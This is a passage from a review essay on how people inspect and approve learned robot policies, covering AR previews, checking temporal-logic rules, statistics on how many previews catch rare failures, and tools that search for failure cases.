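| Neither | 0.193 | 0.333 | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| Language model | 0.313 | 0.462 | 0.319 | 0.156 |
| AR | 0.319 | 0.428 | 0.278 | 0.251 |
| Both | 0.556 | 0.661 | 0.571 | 0.435 |

Across all tasks, having both kinds of help was significantly better than having only one or neither. Having AR alone was not significantly different from having neither, with p-values of 0.32 and 0.41 in the appendix's two analyses. If AR made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time or more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AR preview on its own helps people teach a robot.

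The study was also too small to rule out a benefit from AR. With 12 people in each condition, a simple comparison of two groups would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about one time in five. AR users had their largest relative advantage when the objects were in new places, scoring about four times as high as people with neither. That would make sense if watching several virtual robots at once helped people see how a skill generalises, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.105).

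The combination might work so much better because each kind of help provides something the other lacks. An animation can show that a skill goes wrong over the lime bucket, and the language model can suggest dividing that skill into two. One participant with both didn't trust the model's advice to split up actions because it came without a reason, and said that AR "would prove to me why". People with both also spent more time teaching than people with AR alone or no help, which could explain part of the improvement.

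The condition with both included the model's comments on demonstrations, which Moorman and colleagues left out of the system they recommend. That seems sensible, but it means the recommended combination was not one of the four they tested.

These scores combine several abilities. A participant who sees that the scoop will miss the bucket still has to work out why, and then give a better demonstration before time runs out. A low score could mean the participant didn't notice the fault or couldn't fix it.

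### Predicting how well the robot will do

The participants also predicted the robot's performance, which is closer to what a supervisor does when approving a run. For each task, they rated four statements such as "The robot will succeed at accomplishing the task with the recipe I created." The researchers converted the ratings into a number P between 0 and 1 and compared it with the share of steps the robot completed, C:

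misalignment = |P − C|

A participant with a P of 0.8 whose robot completes 30% of the steps has a misalignment of 0.5. Only people with both kinds of help did significantly better than people with neither. This difference was significant for all tasks combined and for the unfamiliar tasks and layouts, but not for the known tasks. People with AR alone did not do significantly better than people with neither in any of these comparisons.

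Even the positive result may not mean that people became better judges, because the groups were judging different robots, as in the sorting experiment. If everyone had been equally optimistic and had given a P of 0.7 every time, then with the average scores above, people with neither would have been wrong by about 0.51 and people with both by about 0.14. The second group would have looked far better at predicting, although both groups judged the same way. The method also counted "I don't know" as 0, lower than "strongly disagree", so a participant who was unsure could look like one who expected failure.

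An experiment on inspection would need to give every participant the same set of good and faulty skills, as Rosen and colleagues did with motions. Researchers could then compare how many faulty skills people approve with and without a preview.

### The assumption that every grasp works

When Moorman and colleagues preview a whole table-setting task, the software assumes that any object the robot grasps stays in its hand until the robot lets go. Some such assumption is necessary because later skills may depend on where the object is. But it means that the virtual fork moves with the gripper even if the real gripper would close beside the fork. One participant pointed out that the robot would fail if the AR was even a centimetre off.

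This assumption matters mainly for setting the table, because in the soil task the robot held the scoop from the start and never had to pick it up. However, a preview of the soil task can show the scoop entering the bucket but not how much sand comes out.

The scoring was also fairly lenient about dropped objects. In the table task, the robot earned one point for approaching a fork with its gripper open, one for closing the gripper while touching the fork, one for moving to the correct place and one for opening the gripper there. A robot that touched the fork but then dropped it could still earn all four points. The experiment therefore can't show how often people approved a preview in which the fork arrived and a real run in which it didn't.

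Moorman and colleagues suggest using a simulator that can predict failed grasps. A simpler improvement would be to mark the uncertain part of the preview, for example by turning the fork transparent after the gripper closes. The supervisor would know that the rest of the motion depends on a grasp nobody has checked.

### Previews and trust

A preview that always shows successful grasps could lead to overtrust, which means trusting a robot more than its performance justifies. If a real gripper drops three forks out of ten, someone who watches ten previews still sees ten successes.

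The trust ratings in the experiment fit this explanation. Moorman and colleagues found that people who used AR more often tended to trust the robot more (a correlation of 0.140, on a scale from −1 to 1), while people who replayed skills more often on the real robot tended to trust it less (−0.177). Both correlations are weak, and there are other ways to explain them.

Some of the extra trust may have been justified. Greater use of AR was also associated with better task completion (0.212), so heavy users may have trusted their robots more because those robots performed better.

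People's existing attitudes could also explain the higher trust ratings. Participants with a less negative view of robots used AR more, as did those with more robotics experience. These participants might have rated trust higher regardless of what they saw.

Low trust may have led participants to replay skills on the real robot, rather than replays lowering their trust. A participant who is worried about a skill has good reason to test it physically. If the people who replayed most had the worst robots, more replay would probably have gone with lower task completion. Replay and task completion were almost uncorrelated (0.027), although successful repairs during those replays could have hidden such a pattern.

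The correlations may also be due to chance. Each uses 432 data points, apparently 36 people times 12 tasks, but each person rated their trust only once, at the end, so each rating would be counted 12 times. With 36 independent data points, correlations of 0.14 and −0.177 would have p-values of about 0.4 and 0.3. The data don't establish that AR raises or lowers trust, let alone that it causes overtrust.

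The concern about overtrust is still reasonable, because the bottle-opening experiment by Edmonds and colleagues showed that a display can change trust without any change in the robot. Researchers could test for overtrust by giving two groups the same robot with an unreliable gripper. One group would see previews in which every grasp works, and the other would see previews with realistic failures. If the first group approved more runs that then failed, the cause would be the previews' assumption that every grasp works.

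A person may also trust a robot because they feel they understand it. Belardinelli, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Train your robot in AR*. Staff at a Honda research institute could put on a headset in a lobby and teach a virtual robot to use kitchen appliances. As in the group's earlier system, the robot asked questions to generalise its skills, and an avatar acted out plans on request.

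Among the 33 people whose data the researchers analysed, those who felt they understood the robot better also trusted it more after their first session (correlation 0.553, p = 0.033). Trust did not correlate significantly with the teaching score, which measured how much the robot had correctly learned. The average score in the first session was only 0.21 out of 1, while the median trust rating was 69%.

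This is a reason not to treat a feeling of understanding as evidence that someone can predict a robot, though it doesn't prove that the trust was misplaced. People may have trusted the robot to behave predictably while knowing that it had learned little, and 33 people are too few to rule out a modest correlation with the score. The study also had no group without previews. Participants made 19 requests for plans that involved skills they had neither demonstrated nor covered in their answers, presumably because they thought the robot had already generalised that far. The robot found a plan for only six of these requests.

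One participant's comment shows how a teacher can overlook an unstated constraint. The robot asks whether an appliance *can* be used in a certain way. The participant noted that a microwave can heat an egg, but that they wouldn't recommend it. A truthful "yes" might therefore lead to a plan that the person would reject if they saw it.

People had to ask for a preview before they could notice errors in it, and only 20 of the 33 did. The avatar successfully showed a plan for just 23.4% of requests. When it failed, the usual reason was that the robot hadn't generalised far enough to find a plan. In another 11.7% of requests, it found a plan but couldn't finish it, because the arm movements for one appliance didn't transfer to another. That failure is useful in an inspection, because the supervisor learns about the problem before the real robot attempts the task.

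## Whether people can check written rules for a robot

Instead of watching previews, a supervisor could read the rules that every run has to obey. ARC-LfD's constraints, which appear as shapes in the workplace, are simple rules of this kind. For rules that depend on time, engineers often use signal temporal logic, or STL, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as angles, distances and speeds. Two of its operators are enough here:

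- G[a, b], "always", means that a condition holds at every moment from a to b seconds after the start.
- F[a, b], "eventually", means that it holds at one or more moments in that period.

Suppose a robot has to keep a cup of water within 10 degrees of upright for the first five seconds, and bring it to the bowl in that time. In STL, this becomes:

G[0, 5](tilt < 10) ∧ F[0, 5](distance < 3)

Here ∧ means "and", and distance is the number of centimetres between the cup and a point above the centre of the bowl. If the first operator were F instead of G, the robot could obey the rule by holding the cup upright for an instant and tilting it the rest of the time.

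People can write rules like this directly, or a program can learn them from examples of good and bad behaviour, as the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains. Some planners then build a motion that obeys the rules. A VLA doesn't work this way, but a computer can still test its runs against the rules. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) describes a tool that does this in simulation. In one example, a policy puts a bowl in a drawer and closes it. The rules require that the drawer ends up closed, that no contact force on the robot reaches 140 newtons, and that the motor commands stay within set limits. A benchmark that checks only the bowl and the drawer would count a run as a success even if the arm had slammed into the cabinet.

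The tool also scores a run by how close it came to breaking a rule. For the tilt rule above, the score is 10 minus the largest tilt, in degrees, in the first five seconds. A run that reaches 7 degrees scores 3, and a run that reaches 12 degrees scores −2.

### Understanding a rule and judging a set of rules

A computer can check whether a run obeys the rules, but a person has to decide whether they are the right rules. The pouring rule is easy to understand, yet it doesn't ensure that the water goes into the bowl and nowhere else. The robot could visit the bowl at three seconds, move on, and empty the cup over a laptop at six without breaking the rule.

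Adding G[5, 8](distance < 3) would keep the cup over the bowl for another three seconds, but a robot that never tips the cup would also obey that rule. Adding F[5, 8](tilt > 90) would make the robot pour, but it could still pour out only half the water and carry the tipped cup across the table at nine seconds.

A person who understands a rule can tell whether a given run obeys it. To judge a set of rules, they have to consider every run that obeys the rules and decide whether any would be bad.

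Researchers often call temporal logic "interpretable" without testing whether people can check rules written in it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had asked anyone but the authors to interpret the rules. *ROVER* (2025), which describes a way to test robot policies without access to their inner workings, still says that its signal temporal logic (STL) rules should promote "shared interpretability". It also lists as a limitation that human regulators may translate rules ambiguously.

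### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to judge rule sets for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a starting position and a rule set. For each one, they could answer that the rule set was valid (blue would win with every plan that obeyed it), invalid because no plan could obey it, or invalid because some plan that obeyed it would lose.

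The rules appeared as an STL formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants received instructions and practice questions with feedback, and earned money for each correct answer.

On average, they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would be right about 33% of the time. But half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

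This comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because anyone who called a rule set invalid for the wrong reason got no credit. At work, either reason would be enough to reject the rules.

Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The rule sets weren't especially long either. MIT News (2023) reports that each was equivalent to a paragraph of text at most, and quotes Siu as calling them "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

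Training in formal methods, the field that includes temporal logic, helped a little. The correlation between familiarity and score was 0.279. But the 13 people who knew the field well were very confident even when they were wrong, so a supervisor who asks such an expert for a second opinion would learn little from how sure the expert sounds.

The participants were also biased towards approval. They approved rule sets significantly more often than they rejected them, both when the rules were valid and when they allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone checking the pouring rules this way would picture the robot pouring neatly into the bowl and approve the rules without thinking of the laptop.

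They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students and researchers who knew temporal logic judged whether one particular run obeyed a formula. Those participants did better, as one would expect if checking a single run is easier than considering every possible run. But they also had more relevant training and only two answers to choose from, so the comparison is weak evidence that checking a single run is easier.

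### Drawing examples before answering

If people approve rules because they stop at the first good plan, making them look for more plans might help. In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this with 55 people and a similar game. A blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten rule sets as valid or invalid.

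One group only answered whether each rule set was valid. The other two used a form of active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They had to draw three paths that obeyed the rules and won before calling a rule set valid, or one path that obeyed the rules and lost before calling it invalid. In one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the rules.

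| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing paths took almost twice as long and brought no clear benefit. With only about 15 people per group, though, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true improvement of ten points.

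The bias towards approval did not reappear. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rule sets. I therefore treat the bias as a plausible risk rather than an established fact about how people read rules.

The drawings show how someone can understand the rules and still misjudge whether they are valid. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rules. People who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules when the rule set was valid, but less likely when it was invalid. Those who wrongly answered "valid" could draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules, and concluded that no losing path existed. Some of those who correctly answered "invalid" based their answer on a losing path that the rules would have forbidden.

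One participant had a better approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." A supervisor could read the pouring rules the same way, by imagining a robot that wants to spill the water and checking what the rules would let it do.

### How much an approval is worth

Neither paper gives the percentages of valid and invalid rule sets that people approved, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose 70 out of 100 rule sets are valid, and a checker approves 80% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones.

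| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Invalid | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The probability that an approved rule set is valid follows from Bayes' rule:

P(valid | approved) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.56 / 0.74 ≈ 0.76

Approval raised the probability that a rule set was fine from 70% to only about 76%. Refusals were not much more informative, since 14 of the 26 refused rule sets were fine.

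How much an approval raises the probability that a rule set is valid depends on the ratio between the two approval rates. A checker who approves 80% of valid rule sets and 10% of invalid ones would raise it from 70% to about 95%. The 65% accuracy in the follow-up experiment falls between these cases. If people are right 65% of the time about both valid and invalid rule sets, they approve 65% of valid ones and 35% of invalid ones, and an approval raises the probability from 70% to about 81%.

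### Whether the results apply at work

Defenders of written rules can reply that a grid game is artificial and that the participants were not professional validators. Siu and colleagues accept much of this, and don't apply their results directly to real robots. Their participants were new to the task, didn't know what share of the rule sets to expect to be valid, and lost nothing by approving a bad one. People might be more careful if they could lose their jobs over a mistake. Hurley and colleagues add that active learning may need more than one session to work.

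Knowledge of the workplace could also help a lot. A nurse who reads rules for a robot that carries hot drinks may notice that none of them mentions patients in wheelchairs. The game did not test such knowledge, because all the relevant facts were on the screen. On the other hand, a hospital ward lacks the game's simple movements, stationary opponents and exact definition of winning. I think we can learn little from the exact percentages about how well professionals would check rules, but the experiments do put the burden of proof on anyone who says that people can validate a robot by reading its rules.

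Human judgement is needed for the part of a real task's goal that nobody has managed to write down. In the game, a computer could do the judging instead, because winning is easy to define. If somebody can write down the whole goal of a real task, they can add it to the rules.

### Rules arranged in levels

Better notation can make rules easier to understand. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, split long formulas into levels. They use a form of temporal logic without clock times, so F just means "at some point". Suppose a robot must first pick up a bowl and put it on the table, and then do the same with a cup and a spoon in either order. As a single formula, this is:

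F(bowl_up ∧ F(bowl_down ∧ F(cup_up ∧ F cup_down) ∧ F(spoon_up ∧ F spoon_down)))

In the hierarchical version, the top level contains only the order of the jobs, and the lower level defines each job:

- Top level: F(bowl ∧ F cup ∧ F spoon)
- bowl = F(bowl_up ∧ F bowl_down)
- cup = F(cup_up ∧ F cup_down)
- spoon = F(spoon_up ∧ F spoon_down)

In an online survey about a robot arm that sorts blocks, participants saw a formula and chose which of four descriptions matched it. They were right 65.0% of the time with single formulas and 86.3% with hierarchical ones. They also answered faster with hierarchical formulas, averaging 47.1 seconds per question compared with 78.3 for single formulas.

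This is a big improvement, but both averages are probably higher than people in general would score. Luo and Liu recruited 25 people with a background in science or engineering, then excluded the five who scored poorly on these same questions. If those five had all scored 25%, the rate for random guessing, the averages for all 25 would be 57% and 74%. The two versions of each task were also not exactly equivalent.

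The survey tested whether people understood a formula, but not whether they could tell if it ensured that the robot would achieve a goal. Although the hierarchical formula above is much easier to read, a reader could still miss that it allows the robot to put the cup down on its side.

### Help from language models

Most people who know what a robot should do can't write temporal logic, so researchers increasingly have language models write it for them. The person must then check a formula they can't read. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes short explanations that link each part of the formula to the original sentence, and discusses a tool that draws the formula as a timeline.

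Some mistakes start with the user's request. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for vague or ambiguous wording and asks about it before writing a formula. If a user asks for the cup to stay "roughly level for a while", a system like this should ask how many degrees and how many seconds. In a human evaluation, ClarifySTL clarified 93.8% of the faulty requests.

However, a clear request can still produce a wrong formula, and the paper's own worked example seems to contain one. After two questions, the request is that one signal, x₂, should decrease by 0.5 over the 30 seconds after another signal, x₁, first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is:

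F[10, 150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0, 30](x₂ < 0.5)

The arrow means "if … then". By the definitions in the same paper, this formula requires x₂ to be *below* 0.5, not to fall by 0.5, and this requirement applies to the first 30 seconds of the run. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, that period ended 70 seconds earlier. Readers can easily miss this, even in a formula with only two conditions.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) addresses this kind of error by translating each formula back into ordinary language. In one example, a user asks for a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The model writes F[0, 300](blind_closed), which the system restates as the blind being closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects, and the model replaces F with G. The program that restates the formula doesn't receive the original request, so it can't obscure a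 mistake by describing what the user probably meant.

This process raised the accuracy of the four strongest translators from 81–89% to 98–99% in a test with 500 requests, where a language model acted as the user. Experts reviewed 634 formulas that the automatic version had accepted and found 629 correct.

Real people took part in 280 sessions and accepted a formula in 202. The experts' review didn't cover these sessions, so the study doesn't show how often people accepted a wrong formula. A separate test suggests that wrong approvals do less harm when the translator makes few mistakes. When Ye and Yin made the automatic judge wrongly approve 10% of bad formulas, a weak translator's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 62.5%, but the strongest one's fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%.

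Several models checking one another can still miss errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that different models tend to make the same mistakes when they formalise a request, so a majority can agree on a wrong formula. Results also vary with the kind of rule. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), a study of specifications for computer programs, concludes that language models do not reliably capture the intended requirement.

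A correct formula can also refer to the wrong object. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that translates an instruction into temporal logic and identifies the objects in the room that the instruction refers to. The robot's plan depends on both steps, so a person should inspect the map of objects as well as the formula. If the map labels the sugar jar as the bowl, the robot can follow every pouring rule and still pour into the sugar.

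People can also correct a rule by giving examples that it gets wrong. In *CEDAR* (2026), a program needed eight such counterexamples to learn the rule "sleep at night" and five to learn "mining only at night". One expert, an author of the paper, supplied them all. A mistaken counterexample can teach the program the wrong rule.

These methods mostly help to make a formula match what somebody asked for, and do much less about requirements that nobody thought to mention.

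### Showing people what the rules allow

A program could search for runs that obey the rules and show them to the supervisor, who would judge motions instead of formulas. Siu and colleagues recommend testing displays that combine rules with example runs. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating a varied set of runs that only just obey the rules, using a score that measures how close each run is to breaking a rule.

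For the pouring task, such a run might carry the cup at 9.9 degrees for the full five seconds. A supervisor who saw water running down the side of an overfilled cup would realise that the 10-degree limit is too generous. But a run that empties the cup over the laptop at six seconds may obey the original rule by a wide margin, so a search for narrow passes could miss it. The program would also have to look for runs that differ widely from one another, including in what happens after the last time limit in the rules. People are fairly good at spotting a visible collision in a preview. They may well be better at noticing water on the laptop than a clause missing from the rules, but neither paper tests this.

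## What one approved preview says about later runs

Suppose a supervisor watches a virtual arm pour a cup of water into a bowl and approves the skill. The robot then does the job forty times a day for a month. The preview showed one possible run in one state of the kitchen. Later runs can differ because the policy makes random choices, the sensors pick up something new, or somebody has changed the kitchen.

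### Random choices and new sensor readings

Many learned policies, including many VLAs, start from a list of random numbers, called noise, and refine it step by step into a short sequence of movements. They normally draw fresh noise for each sequence, so the same camera image can lead to different movements. ARC-LfD also draws each waypoint at random from a distribution.

In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) tested how much the noise matters by replacing it with one fixed list of numbers throughout a task, without changing the network's weights. With fresh noise, a real arm picked up a block in 80% of attempts. With the best of six fixed lists it succeeded in 98% of attempts, and with another list in 4%, over 50 attempts each.

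These are extreme cases, because a policy that draws fresh noise rarely gets equally bad values throughout a run. Still, a preview made with one set of noise values may be a poor guide to a run made with another. A developer could avoid this problem by saving the noise from the approved preview and reusing it in the run. The lack of variety under fixed noise is an advantage for inspection, though Patil and colleagues list it as a limitation.

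Even with fixed noise, the policy responds to what the robot senses. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, ran two shirt-folding policies from five starting conditions, five times each. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs overall. Both always succeeded from three of the conditions and mostly failed from another. A supervisor who previewed runs only from those three conditions could watch many successes without learning that the policies mostly fail from another.

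*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* lists other things that VLAs are sensitive to, including lighting, object shape and instruction wording. A policy may also fail to react when it should. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the VLAs they tested tended to ignore instructions completely. A supervisor who has approved "pour the water into the left bowl" can't assume that changing "left" to "right" will change the motion.

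### When an approval should expire

Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one of the shirt-folding policies after their laboratory was reorganised. From the same four starting conditions, the policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the reorganisation and succeeded in none of 8 afterwards. A policy with a true success rate of 65% would fail eight times in a row only about once in 4,400 tries, so a change in the room probably affected the robot's performance.

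*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such changes in simulation. It kept the tasks the same and altered the robot's equipment in eleven ways, one at a time, at five levels of severity. The table gives two of the eleven changes as examples, but the success rates are averages over all eleven changes and eight VLAs.

| Level | Camera turned by | Robot's base moved and turned by | Average success |
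|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | – | 93.2% |
| 1 | 2° | 1 cm, 2° | 91.4% |
| 2 | 5° | 2 cm, 5° | 84.5% |
| 3 | 10° | 5 cm, 10° | 76.7% |
| 4 | 15° | 10 cm, 15° | 59.1% |
| 5 | 25° | 15 cm, 25° | 50.9% |

Some of the changes don't alter the camera image. If the calibration between camera and arm is off by 10 degrees, a 40-centimetre movement ends about 7 centimetres from its target, but a preview computed from the first camera image would still look correct. With a 25-degree error, average success fell to 27.9%.

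Larger gripper pads caused another fault that a preview could easily miss. When the pads were 25% too big, no model succeeded in more than 2 of 22 attempts to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. The robot could grasp the mug but dropped it on the way, whereas a preview that assumes every grasp holds would show the mug reaching the microwave.

Errors in the arm position reported to the policy had almost no effect on average, apparently because the models located the arm by sight. Results also differed a lot between models. X-VLA averaged 96.8% over the five levels of bad calibration, but only 32.9% when the camera was turned.

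An approval should therefore come with conditions, such as the policy version, the positions of the camera and robot base, the type of gripper pads and the area where the bowl may stand. If any of these changes by more than a set amount, the approval expires and the supervisor has to review the policy again. The robot could check some conditions itself each morning. A photo of a marker on the wall would reveal a turned camera, and touching a known point on the table would reveal bad calibration.

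The table can't supply the limits for a real kitchen. Cui and colleagues used one type of simulated arm, and they don't claim that their mildest levels match real drift. Several small changes at once could also do more damage than any one alone.

### How many previews it takes

Even if nothing in the workplace changes, one preview can miss a fault that appears only in some runs. Let p be the fraction of runs that fail, and d the probability that a viewer spots a failure when a preview shows one. A preview exposes the fault only if it contains a failure and the viewer notices, which has probability pd. The viewer therefore passes one preview with probability 1 − pd, and passes all of k independent previews with probability

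(1 − pd)^k

The viewer needs roughly 3/(pd) previews to have a 95% chance of catching the fault.

| Runs that fail (p) | Failures the viewer spots (d) | Chance that ten previews all pass | Previews for a 95% chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 60% | 59 |
| 5% | 60% | 74% | 99 |
| 1% | 100% | 90% | 299 |
| 1% | 60% | 94% | 498 |

At 20 seconds each, 99 previews take 33 minutes. That may be acceptable once for a robot that will carry hot soup, but not every time someone moves an appliance.

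The same reasoning can run backwards, from a clean record to the failure rates it rules out. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying policies without access to their inner workings, gives the upper limit after N runs without a failure as about

1 − δ^(1/N)

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. About 45 clean runs are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. If one of the runs fails, the total needed rises to 77.

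Even with a perfect viewer, one approved preview rules out, at 95% confidence, only policies that fail more than 95% of the time. Ten such previews lower that limit to 26%.

A single preview is much more useful for catching a fault that appears in every run. If the robot always mistakes the sugar jar for the bowl, p is 1, so a viewer who spots such mistakes 90% of the time has a 90% chance of catching the fault in one preview.

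A supervisor who previews every run doesn't have to generalise from one preview to later runs. If each preview accurately shows the run that follows, the supervisor catches a fraction d of the failures, no matter how rare they are. With a failure rate p of 5% and d at 60%, about 2% of the approved runs would fail, compared with 5% if the supervisor approved the skill once and never looked again.

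### Where the arithmetic breaks

The formula is valid only if the previews are independent and resemble later runs. If the policy uses fixed noise and every preview starts from the same scene, 59 previews will be identical and give no more evidence than one. Varying the scene helps, but runs of the same task still tend to succeed or fail together.

Cui and colleagues estimated an average success rate from 168,000 simulated runs of 40 tasks. Treating every run as independent gives a 95% interval of 76.5% to 76.9%. Allowing for the similarity between runs of the same task makes the interval about twelve times as wide, 74.2% to 78.9%, which is the precision that only about 1,200 independent runs would give.

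The formula also assumes that d is the same for every failure. A detection rate of 60% could instead mean that the viewer always detects 60% of fault types and never detects the rest, such as a wet cup slipping. If the policy's fault is one the viewer never detects, more previews won't expose it. Even for detectable faults, d may fall as the viewer gets bored.

If a viewer wrongly objects to 5% of good previews, even a faultless policy has only about a 5% chance of passing 59 in a row. The supervisor would therefore need a way to check objections before rejecting the skill.

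### Showing the moments that matter

Fewer previews may be enough if somebody chooses them well. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people the moments when the choice of action matters most. They call a state s critical if

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

Here Q(s, a) is the policy's estimate of the total future reward if the robot takes action a in state s. The maximum and the mean are over all possible actions, and t is a threshold. Suppose the robot has four possible actions. While the cup is high above an empty table, their values might be 10, 9, 9 and 8, so the best is 1 above the mean. At the edge of the bowl, they might be 10, 2, 0 and 0, so the best is 7 above the mean. With a threshold of 5, only the state at the bowl is critical.

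The researchers ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the 10% of states with the largest differences. They grouped similar states into ten clusters and showed people the most critical state from each.

An experiment tested this with 60 people and two policies for a simulated car. The better policy crashed once every 700 time steps on average and the worse one once every 640, but the worse one also failed in a few simple situations. One group saw critical states, another saw a one-minute drive, and a third saw random states. Everyone then said how likely they would be to take control in particular situations.

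People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference. This is good evidence that people can learn more from ten well-chosen moments than from a minute of ordinary driving. However, the critical-states group was also less inclined to take control in important situations overall, even from the worse policy. Their trust ratings favoured the better policy, but not significantly.

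In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, researchers showed 72 people sets of critical states with different faults. People trusted the policy significantly less when it took a wrong action in one of the states, but not when an important state was missing from the set. Viewers may therefore miss omissions. If a robot doesn't classify a child's hand near the cup as important, its preview won't include that moment, and the supervisor has to notice its absence.

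The method also needs suitable Q-values, which a policy trained only on demonstrations usually doesn't have. Huang and colleagues give an alternative that looks for states where the policy strongly prefers a few actions, but they designed it for policies whose training rewards acting randomly when the choice doesn't matter. A policy that copies demonstrations may strongly prefer passing to the left of the kettle just because every teacher went left.

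Later researchers have used the idea in different ways. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts eight works on critical states and notes that their definitions vary. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) presents a way to choose examples to help a person decide when to stop an agent and take over, and its early results are promising but mixed. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) sets out an experiment in which people watch demonstrations and then take tests on how the robot will behave in new surroundings. A supervisor could take such a test before being allowed to approve a skill.

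### Searching for situations that produce a behaviour

A supervisor may already have a particular worry, such as the cup passing over the laptop. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, describe a method that searches for situations in which a chosen behaviour occurs. It favours situations that are also likely at work:

p(t, τ | b̂ = b*) ∝ p(b̂ = b* | t, τ) · p(τ | t) · π(t)

In this formula, t is a situation, τ is the robot's motion, and b* is the behaviour the user wants to see, expressed as a number. The term π(t) is how common the situation is, and p(τ | t) is how likely the robot is to move that way in that situation. The remaining term on the right is a bell curve that is highest when the motion matches b* exactly.

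Suppose the user wants to see the cup pass 0 centimetres from the laptop, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. In 10% of jobs, the bowl is near the edge of the table and the cup passes 5 centimetres from the laptop. In 0.1% of jobs, a toaster is in the way and the cup passes right over the laptop. If the robot moves the same way each time a given situation occurs, the two situations get weights of about 0.061 and 0.001. The method would then show the bowl situation about 60 times as often as the toaster situation.

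To find such situations, the program starts with a random one and simulates the robot. It then changes the situation slightly and simulates again. It always accepts a change that raises the weight, and sometimes one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck on one example. The general version also corrects for any tendency to propose some changes more often than others. A few thousand samples are typically enough, according to Zhou and colleagues.

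In a test of RoCUS, a simulated robot that had learned from demonstrations to move around obstacles mostly went left, although nobody had asked it to. It also passed very close to obstacles, because smoothing the demonstrations had cut corners. In another test, a controller for a robot arm often got stuck under a table divider. In the examples, it did best with targets on the left, and giving the divider more clearance greatly improved its performance on the right.

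A simpler approach is to simulate many situations and keep the most extreme, but Zhou and colleagues found that this tends to produce many versions of the same case. RoCUS finds more varied examples, but someone has to specify the behaviour to search for. A supervisor who never thinks of the laptop won't search for paths that cross it. The researchers also interpreted the examples themselves, so their results don't show how well a nurse or a warehouse worker would interpret them.

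Newer tools search for failures directly. *RoboMD* (2024) trains a program to look for conditions that make a robot fail. *FATE-VLA* (2026) learns to predict which test scenes will cause failures while trying to keep the scenes varied. On four VLAs, it found more failures, and more kinds of failure, than random testing did. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to the shapes of objects until the robot can no longer handle them.

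*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) instead edits real camera images, for example by adding a trash can, to predict how well a policy will work in changed conditions. This could suit a workplace that nobody has simulated. A supervisor could ask how well the policy would work if the kettle were elsewhere in the kitchen, without moving it.

Such a search can save the viewer a lot of time. If half of the selected previews contain a failure, a viewer who spots 60% of failures needs 9 previews instead of 99. But the results are a poor guide to how often the robot will fail at work. *VLAMotor* (2026), which picks test scenes far from the training data, made one VLA fail in 385 of 400 tests, but the same model could still do well in ordinary scenes.

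### Testing instead of looking

Testers have to decide what counts as success before they can estimate a failure rate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, put the cup back on the table and tip it over. Two of them considered this a failure and the third a success. They recommend detailed written criteria, the same starting conditions for every policy, and evaluators who don't know which policy is running.

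They also recommend scoring each part of a task separately. One of their pancake policies succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs, but it flipped the pancake every time and mostly failed at picking it up afterwards. Someone who knew only the 17% success rate might discard the whole policy.

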